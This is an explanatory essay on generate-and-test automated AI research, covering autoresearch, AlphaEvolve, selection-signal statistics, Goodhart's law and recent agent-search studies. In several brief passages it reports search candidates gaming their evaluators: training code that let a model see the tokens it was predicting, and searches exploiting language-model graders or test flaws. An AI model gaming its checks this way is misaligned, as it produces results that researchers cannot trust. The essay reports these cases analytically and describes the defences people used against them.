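# Selection signals and the limits of search-based automated AI research

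## How a generate-and-test research system works

In search-based automated research, a program, usually built around a large language model, proposes many possible improvements to something, tests each of them and keeps those that do best. In 2025 and 2026 such systems produced new mathematical constructions, faster code for data centres and better ways to train other AI models. The tests run unattended, so a system can get through hundreds of ideas over a weekend.

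A generate-and-test system has to produce some good ideas and be able to identify them among the rest. The information it uses to decide which ideas to keep is its *selection signal*. This may be a measured score, the opinion of a human or machine judge, or a measure of how novel an idea is. Much of the disagreement about how far automated research can go is about where good selection signals exist and what it takes to obtain them.

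Many of the experiments involve training language models. Pre-training fits a model to a large body of text by lowering its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next piece of that text. Post-training then adapts the model for use, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the least time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records since May 2024, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes.

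### One cycle of the search

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small program that lets an AI coding agent experiment overnight on the training of a small language model, using a single graphics processor (GPU). It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers as it learns. The agent may change anything in this file. The third contains plain-text instructions to the agent, which the human writes and revises.

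In each cycle, the agent proposes a change, such as a different batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), and edits the training code to make it. The edited code trains a model for five minutes, and the measuring code then computes the model's loss on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and the new version becomes the baseline for the next attempt; otherwise, the agent discards the edit. The system runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

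Each edited version of the training code is a *candidate*. The coding agent is the *proposer*, and the five-minute run and the measurement after it are the *evaluator*. The *harness* is the software around the model that stores candidates, chooses which to build on and allocates the budget. Autoresearch has hardly any harness. Accepted edits accumulate on a version-control branch, and the instruction file covers the other functions.

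The score itself needed some thought. It is the validation loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability the model gave to each actual next token) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

A token is a word or fragment of a word, and a model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens puts models with different vocabularies on the same scale. The fixed five minutes similarly make models of different sizes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps, and the score reflects both effects. Karpathy notes that, because the time is fixed, people with different hardware cannot compare their results.

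The number measured after five minutes of training is a *proxy score*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the researcher's goal, which here was to train a larger model faster. The search was therefore useful only if gains on the proxy carried over to the larger model.

In Karpathy's best-known run they did. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, as Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported. The search used a version of Karpathy's nanochat model with 12 layers. He then applied all 20 changes at once to a 24-layer version, and the time to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). That is a saving of about 11%. (The figure comes from nanochat's own "Time to GPT-2" leaderboard, which is separate from the NanoGPT speedrun.)

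The proposer was wrong about 97% of the time, and the run still succeeded because each wrong guess took only five minutes and the evaluator caught it. The test on the larger model is stronger evidence than the 20 improvements in the search score, since an edit can lower the loss of a short run on a small model for reasons specific to that setting. Still, this is one transfer, reported by the system's builder, between two models that are both small by industrial standards. The code the agent worked on was 630 lines long. Kahn quotes Karpathy's view that doing the same at a leading laboratory is "a lot more complex at scale of course" but "just engineering", a prediction that this run doesn't test.

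The agent mostly found adjustments to settings. Cunningham and Shetty list changes to the optimizer's constants, an added multiplier in the model's attention mechanism, and even changes of random seed. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the model's starting values, so a seed that lowers the loss does so by luck rather than by improving the method. The evaluator could not distinguish lucky seeds from better methods. Karpathy said the work was not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research, but he considered the adjustments real, and he had not found them by hand.

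Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automatically searching over model designs and settings. The loop is much the same, but AutoML systems tend to pick the next change by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas a language model can write arbitrary code and draw on what it has read. A second round gives some support to this distinction. Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in a modified version of NanoGPT, and the time to reach GPT-2 level fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He wrote on Hacker News that some of the gain came from new pieces of model architecture, which a search over settings would not have contained. However, a human had chosen where the agent should look, and that project was full of things that had already worked for other people.

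### Drawing once or building on what worked

The simplest way for a system to use its scores is *best-of-N*, in which the proposer generates N candidates independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The scores don't affect what the proposer generates.

In *evolutionary search* the scores feed back. The system works in rounds, and each round makes new candidates by varying or combining those that scored well earlier. Autoresearch is about the simplest case, with a single surviving candidate at any time. If c is the current training code, c′ the edited version and L the measured loss, the rule is

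next baseline = c′ if L(c′) < L(c), otherwise c.

People often call this hill-climbing. Small gains accumulate, so 20 modest edits together can be worth more than the best single edit among 700 independent ones. Mistakes also accumulate. An inaccurate score in best-of-N affects one choice, but in an evolutionary search, a candidate selected by luck becomes the ancestor of everything after it. Keeping a varied population gives some protection because the search can return to another line of descent.

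### AlphaEvolve and the demand for an automatic score

The best-known evolutionary system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues present in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. Its harness is far more elaborate than Karpathy's. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one component assembles a prompt for the language models, the models write new programs, evaluators run and score the programs, and a database stores them and determines which ones go into later prompts. A fast model supplies a wider range of ideas, and a stronger one supplies better suggestions. The system's early results include a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

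Mathematics suits this design particularly well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. An ordinary search would add or remove a link, rescore the network and repeat. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that generates networks. The rationale is that good mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code.

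One call to a language model costs far more than scoring one network, so a conventional search can try vastly more networks for the same money. For most problems, the team therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and that object's score becomes the program's score. A single slow call to the model then leads to millions of quick tests. This approach depends on a fast, exact evaluator, such as counting links. Training a neural network is neither fast nor exact.

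AlphaEvolve users must supply such an evaluator. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the product's documentation, requires a program to compute a score for every candidate "with no human intervention", so AlphaEvolve cannot search for solutions that a person must judge by hand. The score should rise whenever the solution actually improves, and the same candidate should always receive the same score. An evaluation should take about ten minutes at most. If the real test is slower, the documentation recommends running a quicker check on every candidate and the full evaluation only on promising ones, much as Karpathy searched on a small model and confirmed the results on a larger one.

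In Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads AI for science at Google DeepMind, gives scale as the reason for not using human evaluators. He says people can evaluate candidates in principle, but the question is how many they can assess, and how accurately. He also mentions a harder case, in which the system finds several algorithms that perform equally well. A mathematician would prefer the most elegant one, but nobody has a precise definition of elegance for a program to compute.

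Google Cloud does offer a way round this. An expert looks at pairs of outputs and picks the better of each pair, and the user fits a statistical model to the choices. In the usual form of such a model, the probability that the expert prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(a) − s(b)])),

where s is a function of measurable features of the output. The fitted s then serves as the automatic score. Human judgement has not gone away here. It has moved to before the search starts, where it stays fixed, and it covers only the sorts of output that the expert happened to compare. The documentation warns against the obvious shortcut of letting a language model grade candidates live, on the grounds that such grades are slow and noisy and that the search quickly learns to exploit them (reward hacking, in the jargon).

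Even when a goal is computable, the form of the score affects how well the search works. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem that asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The natural score is the number of touching pairs, but then two cylinders that nearly touch count the same as two that are far apart. Most small improvements therefore leave the score unchanged and give the search no guidance. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

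The same consideration makes it hard to decide how to score incorrect candidates. Google Cloud advises treating correctness as a hard gate, so that an incorrect program fails however fast it runs, and calls this the primary defence against a search that games its metric. Another page of the same documentation, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends partial credit: a program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, because it may be close to a correct one. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict. Partial credit can guide the search towards a correct program, but it also rewards programs that don't work.

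### Outcome-gradable problems and open-ended research

A problem is *outcome-gradable* if people can agree on a score that measures success automatically. The term comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, who had AI agents work on a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The problem is to train a strong model using only the imperfect labels that a weaker model provides. Success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

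PGR = (method's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. An agent can try any method, submit its predictions and get back a score. A higher score on questions held back from training counts as success.

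A different question about the same two models is why a strong student ever outperforms the teacher whose labels it learned from. An agent could use the same data and run just as many experiments, but it would have no score to measure its progress. It would have to decide which explanations are worth testing, what measurement would distinguish them, and when an explanation is good enough to stop. This is *open-ended research*, in which the agent must also decide what to pursue and what counts as success.

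People can sometimes turn a vague aim into a gradable problem, so the boundary between the two can move. The work this takes varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours of preparation for their mathematical problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the form of reward that would steer the system to valid solutions. The experts probably needed longer because they had to find out by experiment what they wanted to ask for, whereas many of the mathematical problems already had a quantity to maximise or minimise. Wen and colleagues expect the work of making problems gradable to become the main constraint on automated alignment research, with agents proposing and running the experiments and people designing the evaluations.

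## What choosing among candidates can gain

Even a carefully designed evaluation will misrank some candidates. The benefit of testing many candidates depends on how closely their scores match their real merits. For best-of-N, a short formula gives this benefit.

### The gain from one round

Each candidate has a true value V, which the researcher cares about but cannot observe directly, and a score S from the evaluator. Across all the candidates the proposer might produce, V has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its correlation with S is r. When r = 1, the score ranks candidates perfectly, and when r = 0, a high score is no evidence of a high value.

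The formula assumes that V and S are jointly normal. Roughly, both follow the bell curve, and the average V of candidates with a given score rises in a straight line with the score. If z is the score, measured in standard deviations from the average score, then

V = μ + rσz + e,

where e is a remainder that averages zero and is independent of the score. The system keeps the candidate with the highest z. Since e is independent of the score, this choice favours neither high nor low values of e, and on average the remainder contributes nothing. The expected true value of the top scorer is therefore

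μ + rσ·m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Compared with a candidate picked at random, the top scorer gains r·m(N) standard deviations of true value. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, a paper on fast database search, uses this result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

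| Candidates N | m(N), the gain with a perfect score | √(2 ln N) | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.93 | 0.77 |

With r = 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates gains 1.62, barely more than the 1.54 from testing ten with a perfect score. Matching the gain from testing 100 with a perfect score would take about two million candidates. With r = 0, the gain is zero for any N, so testing a million candidates is no better than picking one at random.

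These gains are averages, and the two ways of gaining about 1.6 differ in how often they select a worse-than-average candidate. The best of ten candidates under a perfect score is worse than average only if all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand times. The top scorer among 1,000 at r = 0.5 is worse than average about 3% of the time, because the remainder e is still large.

People often replace m(N) with √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is really an upper limit, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest draw cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of δ times every draw. Taking averages and then logarithms gives m(N) ≤ (ln N)/δ + δ/2, and the choice δ = √(2 ln N) makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The limit is 39% too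 high at N = 10 and still 15% too high at N = 1,000. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the main correction, which is to subtract

(ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) ÷ √(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577.

At N = 1,000 this brings the estimate down from 3.72 to 3.27, close to the true 3.24.

The upper limit also holds when the draws are not independent, but related draws usually fall further short of it. This matters for language models, which may propose several versions of the same idea. If a common component gives every pair of true values in a batch a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from a perfect score is half the figure in the table.

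### What the correlation depends on

Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error. Then

r = σ ÷ √(σ² + σ_E²),

where σ_E is the standard deviation of the error. A correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of the true values. The same evaluator can therefore have a high r for a very mixed set of candidates and a low r for a set of near-equals, since r depends on the spread of the candidates as well as on the size of the error.

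An evaluator can err because repeated measurements of the same candidate disagree, or because it consistently measures something other than the goal. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of drug discovery, uses "reliability" for agreement between repeated measurements and "predictive validity" for the correlation with the goal that would remain with very large samples. Repeated runs improve reliability, but they reduce the number of candidates that can be tested and cannot raise r, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the goal, above the predictive validity.

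Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though the tools of discovery improved greatly. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. In their model, as in the formula above, a candidate's test score and its eventual clinical outcome are jointly normal. They asked what share of the candidates that pass the test would have a good enough clinical outcome. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between score and outcome by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even increasing the number of candidates tested by several more orders of magnitude hardly helped.

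The gain formula gives a similar trade-off between the number of candidates and r. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain by 19%, and going from r = 0.5 to r = 0.6 raises it by 20%. A tenfold increase in throughput is obvious, but a difference of 0.1 in a correlation is hard to detect, and Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would dismiss it as experimental noise. An organisation could easily increase its throughput tenfold without noticing that the correlation had fallen by 0.1. Scannell and Bosley suspect that this is part of what happened to the drug industry, but their model shows only that it is possible.

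They also examined tests applied in sequence. With a pass mark that admits the top tenth of candidates, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome needed 14 candidates for each real success. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70, and a smaller share of those that passed were real successes. Adding a test can lower that share if the new test mostly repeats an earlier one and is only weakly related to the outcome. Agreement between two proxy scores is therefore poor evidence that either tracks the goal.

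### Better candidates or better selection

The expected result is μ + rσ·m(N). A better proposer raises μ, the candidates' average value, which improves the result even if the system chooses at random. A better selection signal doesn't change the candidates, but it raises r, so the system gains more from the differences between them.

Better proposals and better selection are easy to confuse because both improve the final result. Suppose 3% of proposed edits are real improvements, about the rate in Karpathy's run, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the good edits and 5% of the bad ones. About a third of the accepted edits are then good. If a stronger language model doubles the share of good proposals to 6%, about half of the accepted edits are good. Halving the rate at which the evaluator accepts bad edits has almost the same effect, so someone who looked only at the accepted edits could not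 tell which change had been made.

To separate the two, a researcher can take a random sample of all the candidates and measure their true value as carefully as possible. The sample's average estimates μ, and the gain from selection is how far the selected candidate's true value exceeds that average. A report that gives only the best result leaves both unknown. In Karpathy's second round, the evaluator stayed the same and the agent received a better place to look for ideas, so the further improvement looks like it came from a better proposer.

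Changing the proposer can also change how much candidates vary. Suppose a new model's average candidate is one standard deviation better than the old model's, but its candidates vary only half as much. With a perfect score and ten candidates, the new model's best is expected to be 1.77 of the old model's standard deviations above the old average, compared with 1.54 for the old model's best. With 1,000 candidates, the old model does better, by 3.24 to 2.62, because its best ideas are further from its average. If the score instead has a correlation of only 0.2 with the quality of the old model's candidates, selecting from 1,000 gains the old model just 0.65, which is less than the new model's average advantage without any selection. A reliable proposer is therefore most useful when the selection signal is weak, while variety helps most when the signal is strong and many candidates can be tested.

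### Gains that accumulate over rounds

Evolutionary search blurs this distinction, because a gain from selection in one round raises the average candidate in the next. Animal and plant breeders have worked with this process for a century, and their basic formula, the breeder's equation, carries over closely. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, states it as

response = h² × selection differential.

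The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average on the measured trait, and the response is how far their offspring's average moves. Heritability, h², is the share of the measured variation that comes from differences parents pass on. When a score is the true value plus independent error, h² corresponds to r², so with r = 0.5 only a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage is real.

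*Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits*, a study of dairy sheep, uses an equivalent form, in which the gain per generation is i × r × σ. The intensity of selection, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen animals are above average. If the breeder keeps one candidate out of N, i is m(N), and the equation becomes the best-of-N formula. Dividing the gain by the length of a cycle in years gives progress per year. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* lists the ways to raise it: measure more accurately, select more strictly or from more candidates, and shorten the cycle.

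Ten rounds of 100 candidates use as many evaluations as one round of 1,000. At r = 0.5, the single round gains 1.62 standard deviations. If each of the ten rounds gains 1.25 on top of the one before, together they gain 12.5. A single round would need at least 10^130 candidates to match this, because the gain within a round grows more and more slowly as N increases.

That figure of 12.5 rests on two generous assumptions. One is that new candidates are, on average, as good as their parent. Most random edits to software make it worse. If the average edit lowers quality by d, a round that always keeps its top-scoring candidate gains rσ·m(N) − d. With σ = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.5, a round of ten candidates loses 0.23, while a round of 100 gains 0.25. The keep-or-discard rule in autoresearch guards against such losses, but only to the extent that its score reflects real quality.

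The other assumption is that each round offers as much useful variation as the first. Suppose instead that the spread falls by a fifth every round. If r somehow stayed at 0.5, the total gain from rounds of 100 could never exceed

1.25 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 1.25 ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 6.3,

however long the search ran. In practice r would fall too, because the evaluator's error stays the same size while the differences it must detect shrink. With a constant error the limit drops to about 3.7, and the first three rounds deliver over 70% of it.

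Strictly, the breeder's equation predicts only the first generation, because selection changes the genetic variation that remains. Hill explains that breeders apply it to later generations by assuming infinitely many genes, each with a tiny effect, so that selection barely changes the variation at any one of them. He calls the assumption biologically unrealistic, but it has worked well for decades, especially in dairy cattle.

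In the best-known long experiment, begun in Illinois in 1896, breeders select maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that the lines selected for high oil were still improving after more than 100 generations, and infers that many genes affect the trait and that new mutations may have added to them. The lines selected for low oil had stopped at almost 0%. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this halt to the limits of measurement, and a similar halt in low protein to the plant's physiology. When breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded quickly, so they still had variation that selection could no longer use in the old direction.

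In a similar experiment, selection on the weight of flour beetle pupae kept working for 130 generations with only a small decline in genetic variation. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that new mutations best explain this. An automated research system has to get new variation from the proposer. These experiments make it plausible that selection can keep working for a long time when many small improvements are available, but they can't show that a given piece of training code has that many left.

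### When the normal assumption fails

Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. How much a search can gain depends greatly on whether the heavy tail is in the true values or in the errors.

If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, testing many candidates gains much more than the table suggests. Suppose the chance that a candidate's value exceeds x falls as 1/x³, which is a power law. With a perfect score, the best of ten candidates is 1.7 standard deviations above average, about the same as with a normal distribution. The best of 100 is 5.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 13.9 above, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 under a normal distribution. Moderate scoring errors also do less harm here, because the rare outstanding candidate's lead over the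 others is much larger than the errors.

Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. An otherwise perfect evaluator might have a bug that gives one candidate in 1,000 an enormous score unrelated to its value. In a batch of ten, the bug rarely appears, and the expected gain is 1.52. With 100 candidates, the gain rises to 2.27. But with 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug and ranks first, so the expected gain falls to 1.19. With 10,000, it is practically zero. A researcher who checked the evaluator on 50 candidates would have a 95% chance of missing the bug.

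Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. They write the score as V + X, the true value plus an independent error, and consider only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. If X has a sufficiently heavy tail, and the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t, then as t rises

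average of V, given V + X ≥ t → average of V.

As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the chosen candidates approaches the average for all candidates. An extremely high score nearly always comes from either an extreme value or an extreme error, and here it is almost always the error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the opposite happens when the error has very light tails, as a normal distribution does. Stricter selection then raises the expected value without limit, provided that the error is independent of the value and the possible values have no upper limit.

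They checked this by simulating best-of-N selection for N up to 65,536. The true values had twice the standard deviation of the errors, except in the case of one error distribution with infinite variance. That ratio corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.89, which is excellent by ordinary standards. With normal errors, the selected candidate kept improving as N grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it improved at first, but in five of the six combinations it began to get worse around N = 100 to 1,000. With infinite-variance errors, selection never achieved anything significant. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates therefore does not show how the evaluator will perform on the extreme candidates that a large search selects.

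Independence matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. With independent errors the top scorer is on average no worse than a random candidate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find that the shape of the tails decides how much this matters. If value and error are jointly normal, and the value varies more than the error, strict selection still raises the value indefinitely, whatever the relation between them. (The gain formula already allows for this, since r includes any such relation.)

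The outcome is far worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, where the largest errors tend to go to the candidates with the least value. There, stricter selection drives the expected value down to its minimum, so the top scorer is worse than a candidate picked at random. They built the example to show what can happen, not to estimate how often it does. But the pattern it assumes is plausible for research code, where a program that does no useful work may be the one that exploits a flaw in the test.

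Selection can also fail when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from average and noisy, though unbiased, for the rest. The very highest scores then come from candidates near the average, because only their scores have errors.

There is little direct evidence on which case applies to automated research. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments had found that selecting hard on such scores eventually made results worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because the errors depend on the value. If so, assuming independent errors is a bigger weakness in the theory than assuming a bell curve, at least for learned judges. The score from a training run is a different kind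 of measurement, and its errors may well behave differently.

Capping the score removes the danger of a single enormous error, but Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback, using the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives the agent no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. A research system has the same problem if a few of its ideas are far better than the rest, since a cap low enough to contain the worst errors may also hide the best discoveries.

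## What search finds when results are scored automatically

The formulas relate a search's gain to its candidates and evaluator, but only experiments can show how good the candidates are in practice and how long a search keeps finding better ones.

AlphaEvolve's results are the most widely known. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, it found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important part of the code that trains Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Georgiev and colleagues later tried it on 67 problems, and it again matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. These figures come from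 the system's developers and their collaborators, and they cover only the final results of the searches, not how the gains grew with the number of candidates.

### An automated executor for research ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed such searches round by round on two AI research problems. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers had found that language models' research ideas often look convincing to experts but work poorly when people carry them out. The team therefore built an automated executor, which takes a batch of ideas in plain English, runs the experiments and returns a score for each idea.

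The executor has three parts. An implementer uses a language model to turn each idea into changes to an existing program. It generates ten versions at once, corrects any that don't fit the program up to two times, and passes on the first version that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker trains a model and records the results.

An idea gets no valid score if its code crashes, so some good ideas fail only because of the model that implemented them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on the post-training task and 90% on the pre-training task. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, 42% and 78% ran successfully, respectively.

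The pre-training task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100 GPUs. Since slow recipes would take far longer to score than fast ones, the search gave every recipe 25 minutes and used 1/loss as a proxy score. The team measured the time to reach 3.28 only for the winner.

The post-training task is to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics. The baseline method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. A candidate's score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a set of validation problems within a fixed training time.

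During early development, several candidates for the pre-training task changed the model so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. In response, Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and checked each model with a function that predicts one token at a time. For post-training, they put the validation code where the executor could not change it.

### How the search worked and what it found

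The search begins with a batch of independent ideas, 50 for post-training and 80 for pre-training. Each later round splits the batch in two. For the *exploitation* part, the model is given earlier ideas that beat the baseline and told to propose variants that combine their strengths. For the *exploration* part, it is given a random sample of earlier ideas and told to propose something completely different from all of them. Exploitation starts at half the batch, and its share rises in later rounds, when there are more successes to combine and a wholly new idea has less time left to be refined.

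Si and colleagues ran this search for ten rounds with each of three models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach loss 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning post-training method in the second round. It found that a simpler rule than GRPO, without the usual corrections that keep each update small, worked better on this task, and then tuned the settings. The search scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the best student on a Stanford course that had set the same task as an assignment, but that lead is too small to mean much. Both scores are the highest of many attempts on the same validation problems, so both probably include some luck, and neither was checked on fresh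 problems. It is safer to say the search matched the best student.

In the ninth round, Claude Opus 4.5 found the best pre-training recipe, which lowered the loss after 25 minutes from 3.255 to 3.141. The recipe combined wider layers, extra connections between layers, a new learning-rate schedule and an average of the model's weights over training. Si and colleagues also list some of Opus's single-change ideas, the best of which reached 3.239, so most of the gain came from combining many changes.

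The human record of 2.1 minutes, from December 2025, is still more than nine times faster, which shows that much better recipes existed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the search had ten rounds and was set up to lower the loss at 25 minutes, while the speedrun's contestants had built on each other's records for a year and a half.

Most of the models' ideas changed the algorithm rather than just the settings, according to a language model that classified them. On pre-training, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas did much worse on average, with a mean loss of 3.89 against 3.25 for its changes to settings. Its best idea was still algorithmic, with a loss of 3.170 against 3.195 for the best change to settings. Opus's best ideas of each kind were almost equal, at 3.141 and 3.147.

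### Evolutionary search against best-of-N

Si and colleagues also compared their evolutionary search with best-of-N sampling, using the same number of candidates for each. The two started at about the same level because the first batch of the search is a set of independent draws. The evolutionary search was clearly ahead from the second round on, as expected if gains accumulate. This comparison covers only GPT-5 on the pre-training task, up to 240 candidates.

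A broader comparison found mixed results. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested 12 simple evolutionary harnesses on five tasks, including packing circles into a square and scheduling computing jobs. They gave each harness the same number of tokens as a baseline that repeatedly asked the model to improve the starting solution without telling it about earlier attempts. On each task, several harnesses beat the baseline and others lost to it, and the winners changed from task to task. On circle packing, the baseline usually did better. Feedback from earlier rounds can help a great deal, but a harness that uses it poorly can do worse than having no feedback at all.

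Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as Si and colleagues' search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet still did better than Opus on post-training, where it reached 69.4% before it stopped improving, while the best of Opus's 500 ideas reached only 61.6%.

### Training the proposer on its own results

An evolutionary search puts what has worked into the language model's prompt but doesn't change the model, so nothing carries over once the prompt is gone. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights so that ideas like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Si and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, an open model. Each step used 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pre-training task. Each pre-training idea needs eight GPUs, so one pre-training step occupied 1,024 GPUs at once.

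The average idea improved. On post-training, mean accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 steps, with failed ideas counted as zero. But the best idea in each batch fluctuated without a clear trend, and one excellent idea is usually more useful in research than many decent ones.

The model had learned to favour simple ideas that were less likely to crash. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, perhaps because they were more complicated, and a crash scored zero. As training went on, the model's reasoning became much shorter and its ideas became more alike. At the start of the pre-training experiment, 51 of the 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation step for another or averaging weights over time. After 68 steps, 119 of 128 did.

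Much of the average gain on pre-training may have come from avoiding crashes. A recipe that matches the baseline scores 1/3.255, or 0.307. If every idea that ran had scored 0.307 and every crash had scored zero, raising the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have produced the observed rise in the mean from 0.194 to 0.246, without any improvement in the ideas themselves.

In the best-of-N formula, training raised μ, the average value, and shrank σ, the spread. The reward was based on the average idea rather than the best in the batch, so it did nothing to preserve the spread. Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising ideas that resembled earlier ones. None brought a clear gain in the first steps, and the team stopped the runs early. So the collapse is a problem with this way of training, and rewarding the best idea in a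 batch might produce a different result.

### What a search does with its attempts

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why some models search better than others. They ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities, writing prompts and designing rules for packing bins. Each run had 30 rounds of ten candidates, and all the models started each task from the same population.

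A model's skill at solving a task without search only partly predicted its final result. When the task was to find a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B did about equally well without search. During the search, Gemini concentrated on one family of routes and kept improving it, while Mistral continued to produce very different routes that were no better.

Zhang and colleagues measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier candidate, and found that average novelty had almost no relation to the final score. The share of new candidates that improved on their parents predicted the score far better. Adding this share to a statistical model that already included the language model's unaided skill and the size of its edits raised the explained variation in final results from 20% to 37%. Novel candidates helped when those in the current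 population were already similar to one another, but hardly at all when they varied widely.

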